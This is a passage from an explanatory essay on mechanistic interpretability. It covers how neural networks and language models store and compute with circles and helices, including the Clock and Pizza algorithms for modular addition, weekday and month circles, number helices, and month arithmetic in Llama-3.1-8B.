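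Networks sometimes use the features that probes can decode from their activations. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the direction that separates text activations from image activations in models that handle both, then removed it while the models worked on problems given only in words. In Chameleon-7B, removing it at layer 5 lowered accuracy by 27.6 points on navigation problems and raised it by 5.6 points on Boolean logic. A probe along the direction also worked best at the layer where removal had the greatest effect.

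BAGEL, another model in the study, has one path for understanding images and another for generating them. A probe along a single direction from the understanding path reached 73% accuracy, but removing that direction did not selectively harm spatial reasoning, whereas removing a direction from the generating path did. A successful probe is therefore a reasonable starting point for finding what the network uses, but distinguishing a case like Chameleon from one like BAGEL's understanding path requires an intervention.

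### A sphere and a helix made to order

All of these experiments start with a trained network and try to work out what it uses. In July 2026, an entrant to BlueDot's puzzle contest instead chose a shape first and trained a small network to store "country" on it. This makes it possible to watch a shape go from being present in the activations to being used by the network.

The network had the same eight yes-or-no outputs as the puzzle network. The entrant reserved three of one layer's 64 numbers for a position in three-dimensional space. In one version, texts that mention a country lie on an inner spherical shell and other texts on an outer one, with both groups spread in all directions from the centre. In the other version, both groups lie around a single turn of a helix, with the country texts closer to its core. The distance from the centre or core shows whether a text mentions a country.

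The entrant tested presence and use separately. The geometry probe tests presence by measuring, as an AUC, how well distance alone separates the two groups. The replacement test, which covers use, sets the three reserved numbers to a "country" point and then to a "no country" point, leaving the other 61 numbers unchanged. The result is the average difference in the network's raw score for "country". A difference of *x* multiplies the network's odds for "country" by *e* to the power *x*.

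| Shape | Stage of training | Geometry-probe AUC | Replacement effect | Probe AUC from the other 61 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere | Shape only | 0.9998 | 0.019 | 0.9998 |
| Sphere | Use rewarded | 0.9997 | 3.08 | 0.576 |
| Sphere | Fewer copies elsewhere | 0.9997 | 3.50 | 0.573 |
| Helix | Shape only | 0.9996 | 0.039 | 0.9996 |
| Helix | Use rewarded | 0.9940 | 1.90 | 0.607 |
| Helix | Fewer copies elsewhere | 0.9927 | 2.69 | 0.568 |

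In the "shape only" stage, training rewarded the network for spreading the texts over the chosen shape and putting each one at the right distance, which it did almost perfectly. Yet replacing a "no country" point with a "country" point multiplied the odds by only 1.02 for the sphere and 1.04 for the helix. This is because the other 61 numbers contained the same information (last column), so the later layers could answer the question without the shape.

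The entrant then rewarded the network when a replacement moved its "country" score and penalised it when the other seven scores moved. They also trained the last layers to follow the three reserved numbers and discouraged copies of "country" that a linear probe could decode. The same replacement now multiplied the odds by about 22 for the sphere and 7 for the helix. The sphere hardly changed, and a plot of it would not have shown the difference. The helix became less exact, with the texts spread less evenly along it and their average error in distance from the core rising from 0.10 to 0.19.

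A final stage of training discouraged copies in the other 61 numbers more strongly. This lowered the probe's score slightly for the helix and barely changed it for the sphere. It also lowered average AUC across the eight outputs to 0.967 for the sphere and 0.958 for the helix, compared with 0.996 and 0.995 when training had shaped the code without rewarding its use.

The entrant then froze the network and ran further tests on texts held out from training:

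- Setting the three reserved numbers to zero reduced the AUC for "country" from above 0.99 to 0.53 for the sphere and 0.57 for the helix, where 0.5 is guessing.
- Swapping the three numbers between texts with and without a country shifted the "country" score by 4.4 for the sphere and 7.2 for the helix, in the expected direction. These shifts were 92 and 128 times as large as the average change in the other outputs.
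- Moving the point gradually from the "country" distance to the "no country" distance lowered the score at every step, by 3.5 in total for the sphere and 5.2 for the helix.

The first test suggests that the other 61 numbers retained little usable information, although probes using them could still do slightly better than chance. Together, the tests leave little doubt that changing the code changes the answer. But training had directly rewarded a large replacement effect, so the tests provide no evidence about how often networks learn to use such shapes on their own.

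The replacement test is also evidence that the arrangement of the points matters, because the "country" points and the "no country" points have the same average position. If the network's score were a weighted sum of the three reserved numbers, the average effect of the replacement would be zero. It is not, so the last layers must respond to something nonlinear, such as distance from the centre. The gradual movement is weaker evidence, because a score that depended on a single direction could also fall steadily along one chosen path.

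The entrant did not work out how the last layers compute the distance, so the experiment does not identify an operation. For the original puzzle network, another contestant had found neurons that together approximate distance from the centre. Even in the helix version, the answer depends only on how far a text is from the core, not on where it lies along the helix, so a straight tube could have stored "country" just as well.

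## What a curve allows that a straight line does not

The argument that a network can compute with a curve has three premises:

1. Some operations cannot work on a quantity that the network stores along a straight line.
2. Trained networks perform those operations.
3. The weights that perform them act on the coordinates of the curve.

If all three are true of a network, the curve is a computational object in that network. The best evidence comes from small networks that do modular arithmetic. This evidence depends much more on what their weights do than on any proof that they needed a curve.

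### Finding a token by its count

Suppose each token in a text has a count, and an attention head has to find the token whose count is five more than the current token's. (Some attention heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku do something similar when they compare the length of a line so far with the usual line width.) The head computes a query from the current token's count, *i*, and a key from each other token's count, *j*. It picks out the right token only if the dot product of the query and key peaks at *j* = *i* + 5.

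If the counts lie along a line through zero, the query is *i* times one fixed vector and the key is *j* times another, so the score is proportional to *ij*. For a given *i*, the score steadily rises or falls as *j* increases, so the head attends most to the largest or smallest count instead of peaking at *i* + 5. Adding constants to the query and the key turns the score into A + B*i* + C*j* + D*ij*, which is still linear in *j* for any given *i*. Softmax keeps the scores in the same order, so it doesn't change which count gets the most attention.

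Now put the counts on a circle with a period of 200, so that each step is 1.8 degrees. The key is the point for *j*. The query is the point for *i* turned a further 9 degrees, and the same two-by-two matrix does this for every *i*. The dot product of two points on a circle of radius 1 is the cosine of the angle between them, so

score = cos(2π(*j* − *i* − 5)/200)

This peaks in the right place, but the peak is very flat. A token whose count is ten away from the target scores 0.951, compared with 1 for the target. Larger weights can make up for this. If they multiply every score by 100, the gap becomes 4.9, and softmax gives the target about 130 times as much weight as the other token. The network can also store the count on a second, faster circle and add the two scores:

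| Distance from target | Score, period 200 | Score, period 20 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.9995 | 0.951 | 1.951 |
| 5 | 0.988 | 0 | 0.988 |
| 10 | 0.951 | −1 | −0.049 |
| 20 | 0.809 | 1 | 1.809 |

The fast circle separates close neighbours but repeats every 20 counts, and the slow circle breaks the tie between the repeats.

So a head cannot do this job with a line and can do it with a circle. But other shapes work too. If the key is (*j*, *j*²) and the query is (2*i*, −1), the score is

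2*ij* − *j*² = *i*² − (*j* − *i*)²

which peaks at *j* = *i*. Replacing 2*i* with 2(*i* + 5) moves the peak to *i* + 5. The keys lie on a parabola here, but the queries lie on a straight line, so only one side of the comparison has to bend. A separate direction for each count would also do, with a matrix that works as a lookup table. The dot product rules out a straight line without requiring any particular curve.

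A transformer may bend a line into a curve when it rescales the residual stream, which it does before each attention or MLP step by dividing the stream by its overall size. Suppose the stream stores a count *j* as (*j*, 100), so that the points lie on a straight line. Dividing each point by its length puts the points on an arc of a circle, and the dot product of a suitable query with these keys again peaks at *i* + 5. In a real model the overall size depends on thousands of other numbers, so the line might bend very little. Still, someone who plots the stream before the rescaling could see a line even though the attention head receives a curve.

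An MLP can compare two counts without a curve if both are available at the same token. One neuron can compute ReLU(*j* − *i* − 5) and another ReLU(*i* + 5 − *j*), and their sum is zero only at the target, where *j* = *i* + 5. This would fit the finding that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct seems to compare numbers using a single direction. Whether a line is enough therefore depends on which component makes the comparison, because a network that cannot make it in an attention score may still be able to make it in the MLP that follows.

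### Adding on a circle

In addition modulo 7, the numbers wrap around after 6, so 5 + 4 = 2. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts two ways to do such sums, likening the first to a slide rule, which adds lengths along a line, and the second to a clock, which adds angles.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add modulo 113 and found that it had learned to do this by adding angles. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network memorised those pairs first and learned to answer the others only much later, a delay called grokking. By then its embedding, which gives each number its starting vector, placed the numbers on several circles. Each circle has a frequency, the number of times you go round it when counting from 0 to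 113. The later layers used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

To add two angles, the network needs the angle-sum formulas from trigonometry:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

The weekday circle has the right spacing for an example modulo 7, with Monday as 0. The number 5 is at Saturday's point, (−0.22, −0.97), and 4 is at Friday's, (−0.90, −0.43). The formulas give

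cosine: (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22

sine: (−0.97)(−0.90) + (−0.22)(−0.43) = 0.97

This is Wednesday's point, which stands for 2. Totals above 6 need no separate step to subtract 7, because going round the circle does that automatically.

The network then gives each possible answer *c* a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), where *w* is the angle between consecutive numbers. This score is a weighted sum of the two coordinates just computed. On a single slow circle, an answer that is off by one would score 0.998, almost the same as the correct answer's 1. With five equally weighted frequencies, the correct answer scores 1 on every circle, for a total of 5, while an answer that is off by one totals −1.97.

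Modular addition does not require a circle, though. If a network stores its numbers along a line and adds them to get *x*, three ReLU neurons are enough to wrap the total:

x − 7[ReLU(x − 6) − ReLU(x − 7)]

For 5 + 4, this gives 9 − 7(3 − 2) = 2. If the result is *s*, the output layer can score each possible answer *c* as 2*cs* − *c*², which is highest when *c* = *s*.

Trained networks don't always use circles. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained many transformers to add modulo 59. Among the one-layer networks that reached 100% validation accuracy, only 34% had circular embeddings. For networks with two to four layers, the share was between 6% and 12%. Some of the others had embeddings that resembled lines or three-dimensional curves, and the researchers left the study of those networks' algorithms for later work. Their test for circularity was strict, so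 a network could fail it and still use a circle for part of the computation. But the task allows other codes, so we can't infer that a network computes with a circle just because it can add.

### What the weights do with the circle

For the network that adds modulo 113, Nanda and colleagues could follow the sines and cosines from one end to the other. The matrix that turns MLP neurons into scores for the answers has, to a close approximation, only ten active directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Along these directions the neurons deliver the products in the angle-sum formulas. One of them, for example, carries

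44.6 cos(wa) cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa) sin(wb)

which is close to 44 cos(w(a + b)). Replacing what each direction carries with the exact cosine or sine of the sum would preserve 93% to 98% of its variance.

They also tested whether the network relied on these directions. Keeping only the ten directions in the MLP's activations halved the network's loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Removing only those ten raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that results from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

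Zhong and colleagues added a test in which the geometry predicts the network's mistakes. They started with a network whose attention gives fixed, equal weight to the two numbers, so it can only average their points before the MLP. For 5 + 4 modulo 7, the average is (−0.56, −0.70), which lies inside the circle at 231.4 degrees, halfway between the angles for 5 and 4. Doubling that angle gives 462.9 degrees, or 102.9 after subtracting a full turn, which is the angle for 2. Zhong and colleagues call this method the Pizza because the averages for pairs with the same answer fall in the same pair of opposite slices. The Clock is their name for the method that multiplies the coordinates directly.

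The Pizza cannot tell pairs of opposite points apart, because they all average to the centre of the circle. On a clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, and so are 2 and 8, but their sums are 8 and 10. When Zhong and colleagues reduced the network's embedding to a single circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it failed on pairs at particular distances from each other, as expected if it used the Pizza. With three circles it reached 91.4%, since numbers that are opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another. These errors are better evidence for the Pizza than high accuracy would be, because seven separate detectors, or any other lookup table, would not be expected to fail on opposite points.

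### How ReLU neurons add angles

The MLP took longer to explain, because the angle-sum formulas require multiplication and a ReLU neuron cannot multiply. Nanda and colleagues had shown, by running every input, that the right products came out, but not how the MLP computed them.

A later hypothesis was that the neurons multiply by computing squares. Since xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4, a network that can square can also multiply, and a few ReLU neurons can approximate the squaring function with straight line segments. This would work, but researchers eventually found a different explanation in the weights.

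Zhong and colleagues had already noticed that the Pizza needs only absolute values, which two ReLU neurons can compute. For any angle *t*, |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is roughly cos 2*t*. Applied to the average (−0.56, −0.70), this gives −0.14 for the new cosine, and a similar formula along the diagonals gives 0.79 for the new sine. This point is at about 100 degrees, easily close enough to 102.9 to identify the answer as 2. Opposite slices can share an answer because opposite points have the same absolute values. For example, 1 + 1 also makes 2, and its average is at 51.4 degrees, opposite the average for 5 + 4.

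Real networks use many more neurons than this recipe does. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) worked out how these neurons work together in a network with fixed attention. Each neuron measures the average point along a direction at angle φ and applies ReLU. It then adds most to the scores of answers near the angle 2φ. In the example, a neuron pointing at 231.4 degrees responds most strongly and adds most to the score of the right answer, at 102.9 degrees. Neurons pointing 30 degrees to either side respond less. They add most to the scores of answers 60 degrees to either side of the right one, so their contributions balance around it.

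If the neurons' directions are spread evenly round the circle, adding their votes is a way of estimating an integral. Each neuron contributes one rectangle to the area under a curve:

∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

The right-hand side is the score that the network needs, multiplied by a constant. The integral runs over a full turn, and a separate factor accounts for how far the average is from the centre. When Yip and colleagues ran the network on every input, the sum over the real neurons differed from the integral by 3% to 5%. They also used the weights alone to prove an upper limit on this error. That limit was much looser, at 48% to 70%, because they could not fully account for how errors from different neurons cancel.

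They repeated the analysis on 151 networks with different random starting weights. In 100 of these, every neuron used the same main frequency for its input and its output. In those 100 networks, the errors were below 10% for 82% of the frequencies. The explanation therefore fits most of the networks well, but not all.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, found the same doubled angles in a network with one hidden layer. They also proved a formula for how the neurons' contributions combine when neurons square their inputs instead of applying ReLU. Errors from individual neurons mostly cancel. For 5 + 4 modulo 7, with equal weight on all three possible frequencies, the formula gives the correct answer, 2, a score of 1.25. The answers 3 and 1, which are the doubles of 5 and 4 modulo 7, get 0.375 each, and every other answer gets −0.5.

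Researchers still disagree about how many algorithms there are. Zhong and colleagues thought that networks with ordinary attention used the Clock. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined what the MLP neurons receive in hundreds of trained networks, and found that the averaged points fill a disc in networks with either kind of attention. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise in practice. Scores alone could not have settled this, because the Clock's formula fits the final scores of Yip and colleagues' network better than the Pizza's does (an R² of 0.98 compared with 0.86), even though that network uses the Pizza. The Clock's formula fits better because weaker circles at twice the main frequencies correct the errors on opposite pairs.

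Networks that receive the two numbers side by side don't have to average them. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that these networks keep both angles, so the inputs to their neurons trace a doughnut-shaped surface instead of a disc. This may be why Sager, Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, did not find the Pizza in networks of this kind. They varied the training method for addition modulo 31, and every method that led to grokking produced a computation with sines and cosines. The number of neurons that accounted for most of the computation still varied, from about 154 to 254 out of 256, so the circle is a more stable description of these networks than a list of their neurons.

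*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same pattern in an image-generating network trained to take pictures of two numbers and draw their sum. Its attention layer supplied the separate sines and cosines, and its feed-forward layer contained their products.

No one in these disputes doubts that the operation uses sines and cosines of the inputs. The result also depends on how the numbers are arranged on the circle, since swapping 4 and 5 would make the sums wrong. The circle is therefore a computational object in the full sense in these small networks.

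### Is a circle just two linear features?

A sceptic can accept all of this and still deny that the network uses the circle in its computation, because each neuron only measures activations along a direction. The network might have two ordinary linear features, a cosine and a sine, and the circle would be what we see when we plot one against the other.

This is a fair description of how the network stores a number and a complete description of some later steps. When the network that adds modulo 113 scores its answers, it multiplies the cosine of the sum by one set of weights and the sine by another, then adds the results. Each coordinate therefore contributes to the score independently of the other.

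The step that adds the angles is different. The essay *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* points out that a function which starts with a linear map is no more linear for it. What matters is what happens to the measurements next, and a transformer has several ways to combine them nonlinearly:

- The rescaling step divides every coordinate by a size that depends on all of them.
- An attention score multiplies measurements of one token by measurements of another, and softmax then makes each token's weight depend on the scores of the rest.
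- A gated MLP neuron, as in Llama and Qwen, computes σ(*x*)*y* from two measurements of the same token. The usual choices of σ satisfy σ(x) − σ(−x) = x, so two such neurons can produce the exact product *xy*. Eight would be enough for both angle-sum formulas.

The formulas also need both coordinates of each number. The cosine is −0.22 for both 2 and 5, so a network that had only the cosine would give the same answer for 5 + 4 and 2 + 4. Even the cosine of the sum depends on the two sines. By contrast, a later layer can use either of two unrelated features, such as whether a text is a question and whether it mentions a dog, without the other. Calling the circle "two linear features" is accurate but leaves out the rule for combining them and the even spacing that makes the rule work.

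The objection does show that finding weights that point into the plane of a circle isn't enough, because a neuron that measures only the cosine has such weights too. We also have to know what the network does with the measurements.

### Interference from other features

The arithmetic networks have plenty of room, with 128 dimensions or more for a handful of circles. In a language model, superposition probably means that other features disturb every measurement. Some researchers argue that this favours linear codes. If a later layer responds linearly to a feature, a disturbance of 0.1 has the same effect at any strength. If the layer responds to the feature's square, the same disturbance changes the response by 0.21 at strength 1 and 2.01 at strength 10.

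Some nonlinear codes are fragile. In the onion code described earlier, the sequence A, B, B has the value 0.44, and adding 0.2 would turn the last B into an A. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* gives the example of a code that stores a list of the active features' index numbers. One wrong index replaces a feature with an unrelated one, and codes with such abrupt changes are also hard to learn by gradient descent.

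A smooth curve avoids this problem because a small disturbance moves a value only to a nearby value. A curve can also resist disturbances better than a line. If 200 counts are spread along a line from −1 to 1, they are 0.01 apart, and a disturbance of 0.1 can shift the count by about ten. Around a circle of diameter 2, they are 0.031 apart, and the same disturbance shifts the count by about three. However, the circle takes up a second dimension, and a curve that bent back close to itself would lose this advantage.

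Garg and colleagues' theorems also count against the idea that interference makes linear decoding necessary. With *k* features active, the number of dimensions needed in the worst case grows roughly as *k*² for linear decoding but only as *k* for nonlinear decoding, so nonlinear decoding is less limited by interference.

A single layer of neurons cannot achieve this benefit by decoding each feature separately. Garg and colleagues proved that adding a constant and a ReLU to a linear probe barely changes the number of dimensions it needs. The better result depends on a decoder that recovers many features together, and *High-probability guarantees* cites a proof that transformers can implement such decoders. It also shows that the gap between linear and nonlinear decoding matters less for typical inputs. If the feature directions are random and a small chance of failure is acceptable, the number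 of dimensions needed for linear decoding grows only in proportion to the number of active features.

None of this suggests that a network would save space by using circles. In Garg and colleagues' terms, a circle is two features that are active together. Suppose a network already has 50 active features out of 100,000 and needs to store one of 200 counts. Giving each count its own direction adds 200 possible features, but only one is active at a time. A circle adds two possible features, both active. In the worst case for linear decoding, the number of active features affects the dimensions needed much more than the number of possible features does, so the circle would need about 4% more dimensions than separate directions. It would also require finer measurements to tell 200 neighbouring points apart. If language models store quantities on circles, the reason is more likely to be the operations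 they perform or the statistics of their training text.

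## Circles and helices for days, months and numbers in language models

The small networks that add modulo 113 or 59 were trained only on that task. Language models learn from general text, where sums with days and months are rare, so they might handle these sums quite differently. Researchers have found circles for days and months in several language models, and helices for ordinary numbers, but it is less clear what the models do with these shapes. In the most detailed study so far, Llama-3.1-8B added months on circles that repeat about every ten steps instead of every twelve.

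### Replacing Monday with Thursday

Engels and colleagues gave three models prompts such as "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is", and similar ones about months. They combined seven days with seven offsets to make 49 weekday prompts, and twelve months with twelve offsets to make 144 month prompts.

| Model | Weekdays correct | Months correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
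| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

GPT-2 has clear circles for both days and months but did about as well as guessing, so a model can evidently have the circle without being able to do the arithmetic. Llama and Mistral did much better, but they failed at the same kind of sum when it was written in plain numbers, such as 5 + 3 modulo 7.

Engels and colleagues then intervened on Llama and Mistral. They worked on the token for the day or month, one layer at a time:

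1. They found the five directions along which the activations varied most across prompts (the top five principal components).
2. Within those five dimensions, they fitted a linear map that sent each activation as close as possible to its day's place on an ideal circle. The map picks out a plane.
3. They moved the activation to a different day's place in that plane. The new position came from the ideal circle, not from a run on another prompt.
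4. They replaced everything outside the plane with its average over all the prompts.

If the prompt asks for two days from Monday and the new position is Thursday's, the model should answer Saturday instead of Wednesday. The experiment measured the effect by comparing the two answers' logits, the raw scores that softmax turns into probabilities, for 294 combinations of prompt and new day and 1,584 combinations of prompt and new month.

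They also tried three other interventions. One replaced the whole activation with the activation from the other day's run, which sets a rough upper limit. Another replaced only the five principal components. The last replaced the whole activation with the average, which removes the information about the day.

In the early layers, moving the point on the circle had almost the same effect as replacing the whole activation, especially for weekdays. It usually did better than replacing the five principal components. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the final token.

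Two coordinates are therefore enough to specify which day the later layers use. The comparison with the five-component intervention is less informative than it looks, because that intervention left traces of the original day in the rest of the activation. Those traces could interfere with the new day, whereas the circle intervention averaged them away. The plane of the circle also lies inside the five-dimensional space, so the circle intervention could hardly have worked better by carrying more information.

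Engels and colleagues also found a weekday plane in Mistral by grouping similar SAE directions, a method given no information about weekdays. This is good evidence that the fitting procedure did not create the circle. Intervening at layer 8 with a circle fitted in that plane put the new answer's logit 2.01 above the old one's on average, compared with 2.58 for a circle fitted in the usual way. At layer 6, the plane from the layer 8 SAE still put the new answer's logit 2.32 ahead, while the ordinary layer 8 circle only made the two logits about equal.

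They also moved Mistral's activations to points all over the plane, on and off the circle. The model's answer depended mainly on the angle, so the plane divided into wedges, one for each day. A model that used a single direction could not produce this pattern, so both coordinates matter. But the pattern doesn't show that it matters which days are neighbours, because seven separate detectors could also produce it if each responded to activations pointing towards its own day.

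Engels and colleagues describe these circles as "the fundamental unit of computation" for the tasks, but they give little evidence about the computation itself. At Mistral's final token, no circle of answers was visible in the largest principal components. They found one at layer 25 only after using regression to subtract everything that depended on the starting day alone or the offset alone. They suggested that the late MLPs might be using the Clock or the Pizza algorithm, but did not look for either in the weights. A circle of answers could equally well appear after the model has added the numbers some other way and is about to output a day.

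Mistral's mistakes don't settle the matter either. Of its 19 wrong answers about months, 17 were one month too early, including four where it answered December instead of January. A rotation that stops slightly short would explain this, but so would an ordinary sum that comes out one too small, since 12 is December and 13 wraps round to January.

### Nothing much between Monday and Tuesday

If the weekday circle represented time continuously, Monday evening should lie between Monday and Tuesday. Engels and colleagues found a hint of this in Mistral, where "very late on Monday" was shifted slightly towards Tuesday and "very early on Monday" towards Sunday.

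Gupta and colleagues repeated the test in Llama-3.1-8B with explicit clock times. They saw the same shifts, but the largest was 6.3 degrees, at most about a seventh of the way to the next day. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of a similar size.

They then used prompts that end just before an hour, such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the weekday's activation along the circle, halfway to the next day, changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. Moving it the same distance in a direction outside the circle's plane changed the prediction by one to two hours. The model therefore represents the time of day outside that plane.

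Uncertainty about the day doesn't produce activations in the gaps between days on the circle either. When a prompt said that a flight usually left on Monday and sometimes on Tuesday, the activation moved along one day's radius towards the centre of the circle, rather than around it towards the other day.

These results count against a continuous ring, but the model could still add days by rotation, because adding whole days requires only seven points in the right places. Similarly, the network that adds modulo 113 never had to represent fractional values such as 5.5.

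### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) made a similar case for ordinary numbers in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%.

In GPT-J's activations for the numbers 0 to 99, the direction of greatest variation rises almost steadily with the number. Other parts of the activation repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark combined the two patterns in one formula:

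activation for *a* ≈ C × [*a*, cos(2π*a*/T), sin(2π*a*/T)], with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The bracket contains nine functions of *a*, one for the line and two for each of the four circles. The fitted matrix C gives each function a direction in the residual stream. A line combined with one circle makes a helix, the shape of a coiled spring, and the paper calls the version with four circles a generalised helix. As in the attention head that attends to a count, the fast circles separate neighbouring numbers, and the slow one separates numbers that the fast circles place at the same point.

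To test the formula, they ran the model on a sum with the wrong first number, replaced that number's activation with the formula's value for the right one, and measured how much the logit of the right answer rose. For comparison, they also inserted the real activation, its first nine principal components, the four circles without the line, and a nine-term polynomial in *a*. The table shows each substitute's effect at its best layer, as a percentage of the real activation's effect, for addition and five other tasks in GPT-J.

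| Task | Helix | Circles only | Nine components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding *b* | 86% | 82% | 73% | 37% |
| Subtracting 23 | 95% | 88% | 83% | 39% |
| Dividing by 5, rounded down | 83% | 78% | 96% | 83% |
| Multiplying by 1.5 | 66% | 62% | 85% | 62% |
| Remainder after division by 2 | 113% | 114% | 102% | 90% |
| Solving *x* − *a* = 0 | 68% | 65% | 71% | 44% |

For addition, the circles alone did nearly as well as the helix and far better than the polynomial, so most of the helix's performance comes from its periodic part. The helix did worse than the principal components on division, multiplication and the equation, which suggests that the activations contain something else that those tasks require.

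Kantamneni and Tegmark also ran two checks on whether the formula was simply flexible enough to fit anything. When they shuffled the numbers before fitting, the fitted helix had no effect on the model. When they fitted the helix to 80% of the numbers and tested it on the other 20%, it still did better than the principal components. So the formula predicts where an unseen number lies well enough for the later layers to use it. That is a stronger result than decoding, though a hundred separate detectors would also work with the predicted points.

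Their explanation of how GPT-J adds is a version of the Clock:

- Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for *a* and *b* to the final token.
- The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for *a* + *b*.
- The MLPs in layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into scores for the possible answers.

Several measurements support this outline. At some layers, the nine-function helix for the sum had more effect on the answer than 27 principal components of the final token's activation. GPT-J got 80% of the prompts right when all but about 1% of its neurons were fixed at their average values. Kantamneni and Tegmark approximated each of the remaining neurons' inputs with a combination of *a*, *b*, *a* + *b* and cosines of them, which worked about 75% as well as the real inputs.

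Kantamneni and Tegmark expected the MLPs to use the angle-sum formulas, but they could not isolate that computation and say they do not know the exact mechanism. The inputs and outputs of layers 14 to 18 are known, and "rotation" describes the difference between them. In Llama3.1-8B, the helix for the sum had less effect than in the other two models, and they suspected that its gated MLPs add in some other way.

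They also proposed a reason why a model might use circles. A straight line fitted to GPT-J's number activations accounted for 99.7% of the variance, but adding numbers by adding their positions on the line gave the right answer for fewer than 20% of sums below 100. GPT-J got more than 80% right. A line can fit well overall and still have errors larger than the gap between neighbouring numbers.

GPT-J's mistakes are consistent with this account. Of the wrong numbers it gave, 45.7% were exactly 10 too low and 27.9% were exactly 10 too high. An error of 10 leaves the position on the three fast circles unchanged and moves it by only 36 degrees on the slow one. But a model that computed the units and tens digits separately would probably make the same mistakes.

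### Arithmetic by many small rules

Some researchers doubt that language models have a single method for addition. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four models, including GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each middle and late layer were enough for the models to answer correctly. Many of these neurons responded to simple patterns. For example, one neuron in Llama3-8B responds to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of answers in that range.

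One rule like this can't answer "226 − 68", but several together can. Suppose one neuron boosts answers from 150 to 180, another boosts answers ending in 8, and a third boosts answers from 140 to 165. Only 158 is boosted by all three. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the most important neurons to rules of this general kind, and concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" instead of an algorithm.

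This conflicts with the helix account less than it seems to. A neuron that favours answers ending in 8 follows a pattern that repeats every 10 numbers, and one that favours a wide range of answers looks like one hump of a slow wave. In the network that adds modulo 113, each neuron also looks like a crude rule, and the algorithm appears only when we add up the contributions of many neurons. The two accounts differ over whether the neurons in a language model combine in the same orderly way, and we cannot answer that by classifying neurons one at a time.

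A second rival explanation is that models work out each digit separately. For example, a model could find the last digit of 37 + 48 by looking up 7 and 8 in a table with a hundred entries. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found largely distinct groups of neurons in Llama 3 8B for the different digits of an answer. With strict criteria for membership, the groups overlapped by less than 2%, but with the criteria that worked best, they included 60% of the MLP neurons in the relevant layers.

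Such a table is hard to distinguish from a rotation by probing, because a circle with period 10 carries the same information as the last digit. Unlike a rotation, a table would work with the ten digits in any order. Finding the circles is not enough either. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that periodic patterns appear in the number representations of language models in general, but that the training data, architecture, tokenizer and optimizer determine whether a linear probe can separate the numbers by remainder.

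A model that represents the inputs to a sum on clean circles may not represent the sum on one. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) trained linear probes on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model that had been fine-tuned on arithmetic. At the position where the model gives its answer, the probes could find the last digit of each input but almost no trace of the last digit of the sum. However, *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors, cites a finding that accuracy depends on how closely the stored answer follows sine waves.

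### Six months after August is fourteen

Feucht and colleagues connected the two lines of work by asking how Llama-3.1-8B finds the month that is six months after August. Their patching experiments had shown that the layer 18 MLP combines the month with the offset. If the MLP rotates August halfway round a twelve-month circle, it gets February directly. If it adds 8 and 6 as ordinary numbers, it gets 14, which a later layer has to convert into February.

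The two methods store different things. Consider the sums 3 and 15, which both stand for March.

| Period of the circle | Angle for 3 | Angle for 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 90° | 90° |
| 10 | 108° | 180° |
| 20 | 54° | 270° |

The numbers 3 and 15 are the same point on the twelve-month circle, so no later layer could distinguish them from that circle alone, but they are different points on the other two circles.

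To find out which was right, Feucht and colleagues patched part of the activation from a month question into an ordinary sum, using the subspace that carries the answer in both tasks. When the activation came from "six months after August", the model tended to answer 14. It gave the predicted sum more than 60% of the time across the month questions, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114. It never answered with a month. Questions with sums of 3 and 15 led to different numbers, even though both answers are March, so a twelve-month circle can't be the only code for the answer at this point in the model.

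The reverse patch also worked. Inserting part of the activation from "6+8=" into any month question made the model tend to answer February. The patch succeeded on months about as often as the model normally answers such questions correctly, and at least 40% of the time on weekdays and hours.

The model's errors also suggest that it adds the numbers and then converts the sum to a month, rather than moving around a circle of months. It answered every month question correctly when the sum was 12 or less, but its accuracy was 55% when the sum was higher. On a circle, going past December would be no harder than any other step. For 63% of the questions the model got wrong, the patch produced the correct sum. For "twenty months after October", for example, the model had correctly computed 30 but failed to convert it to June.

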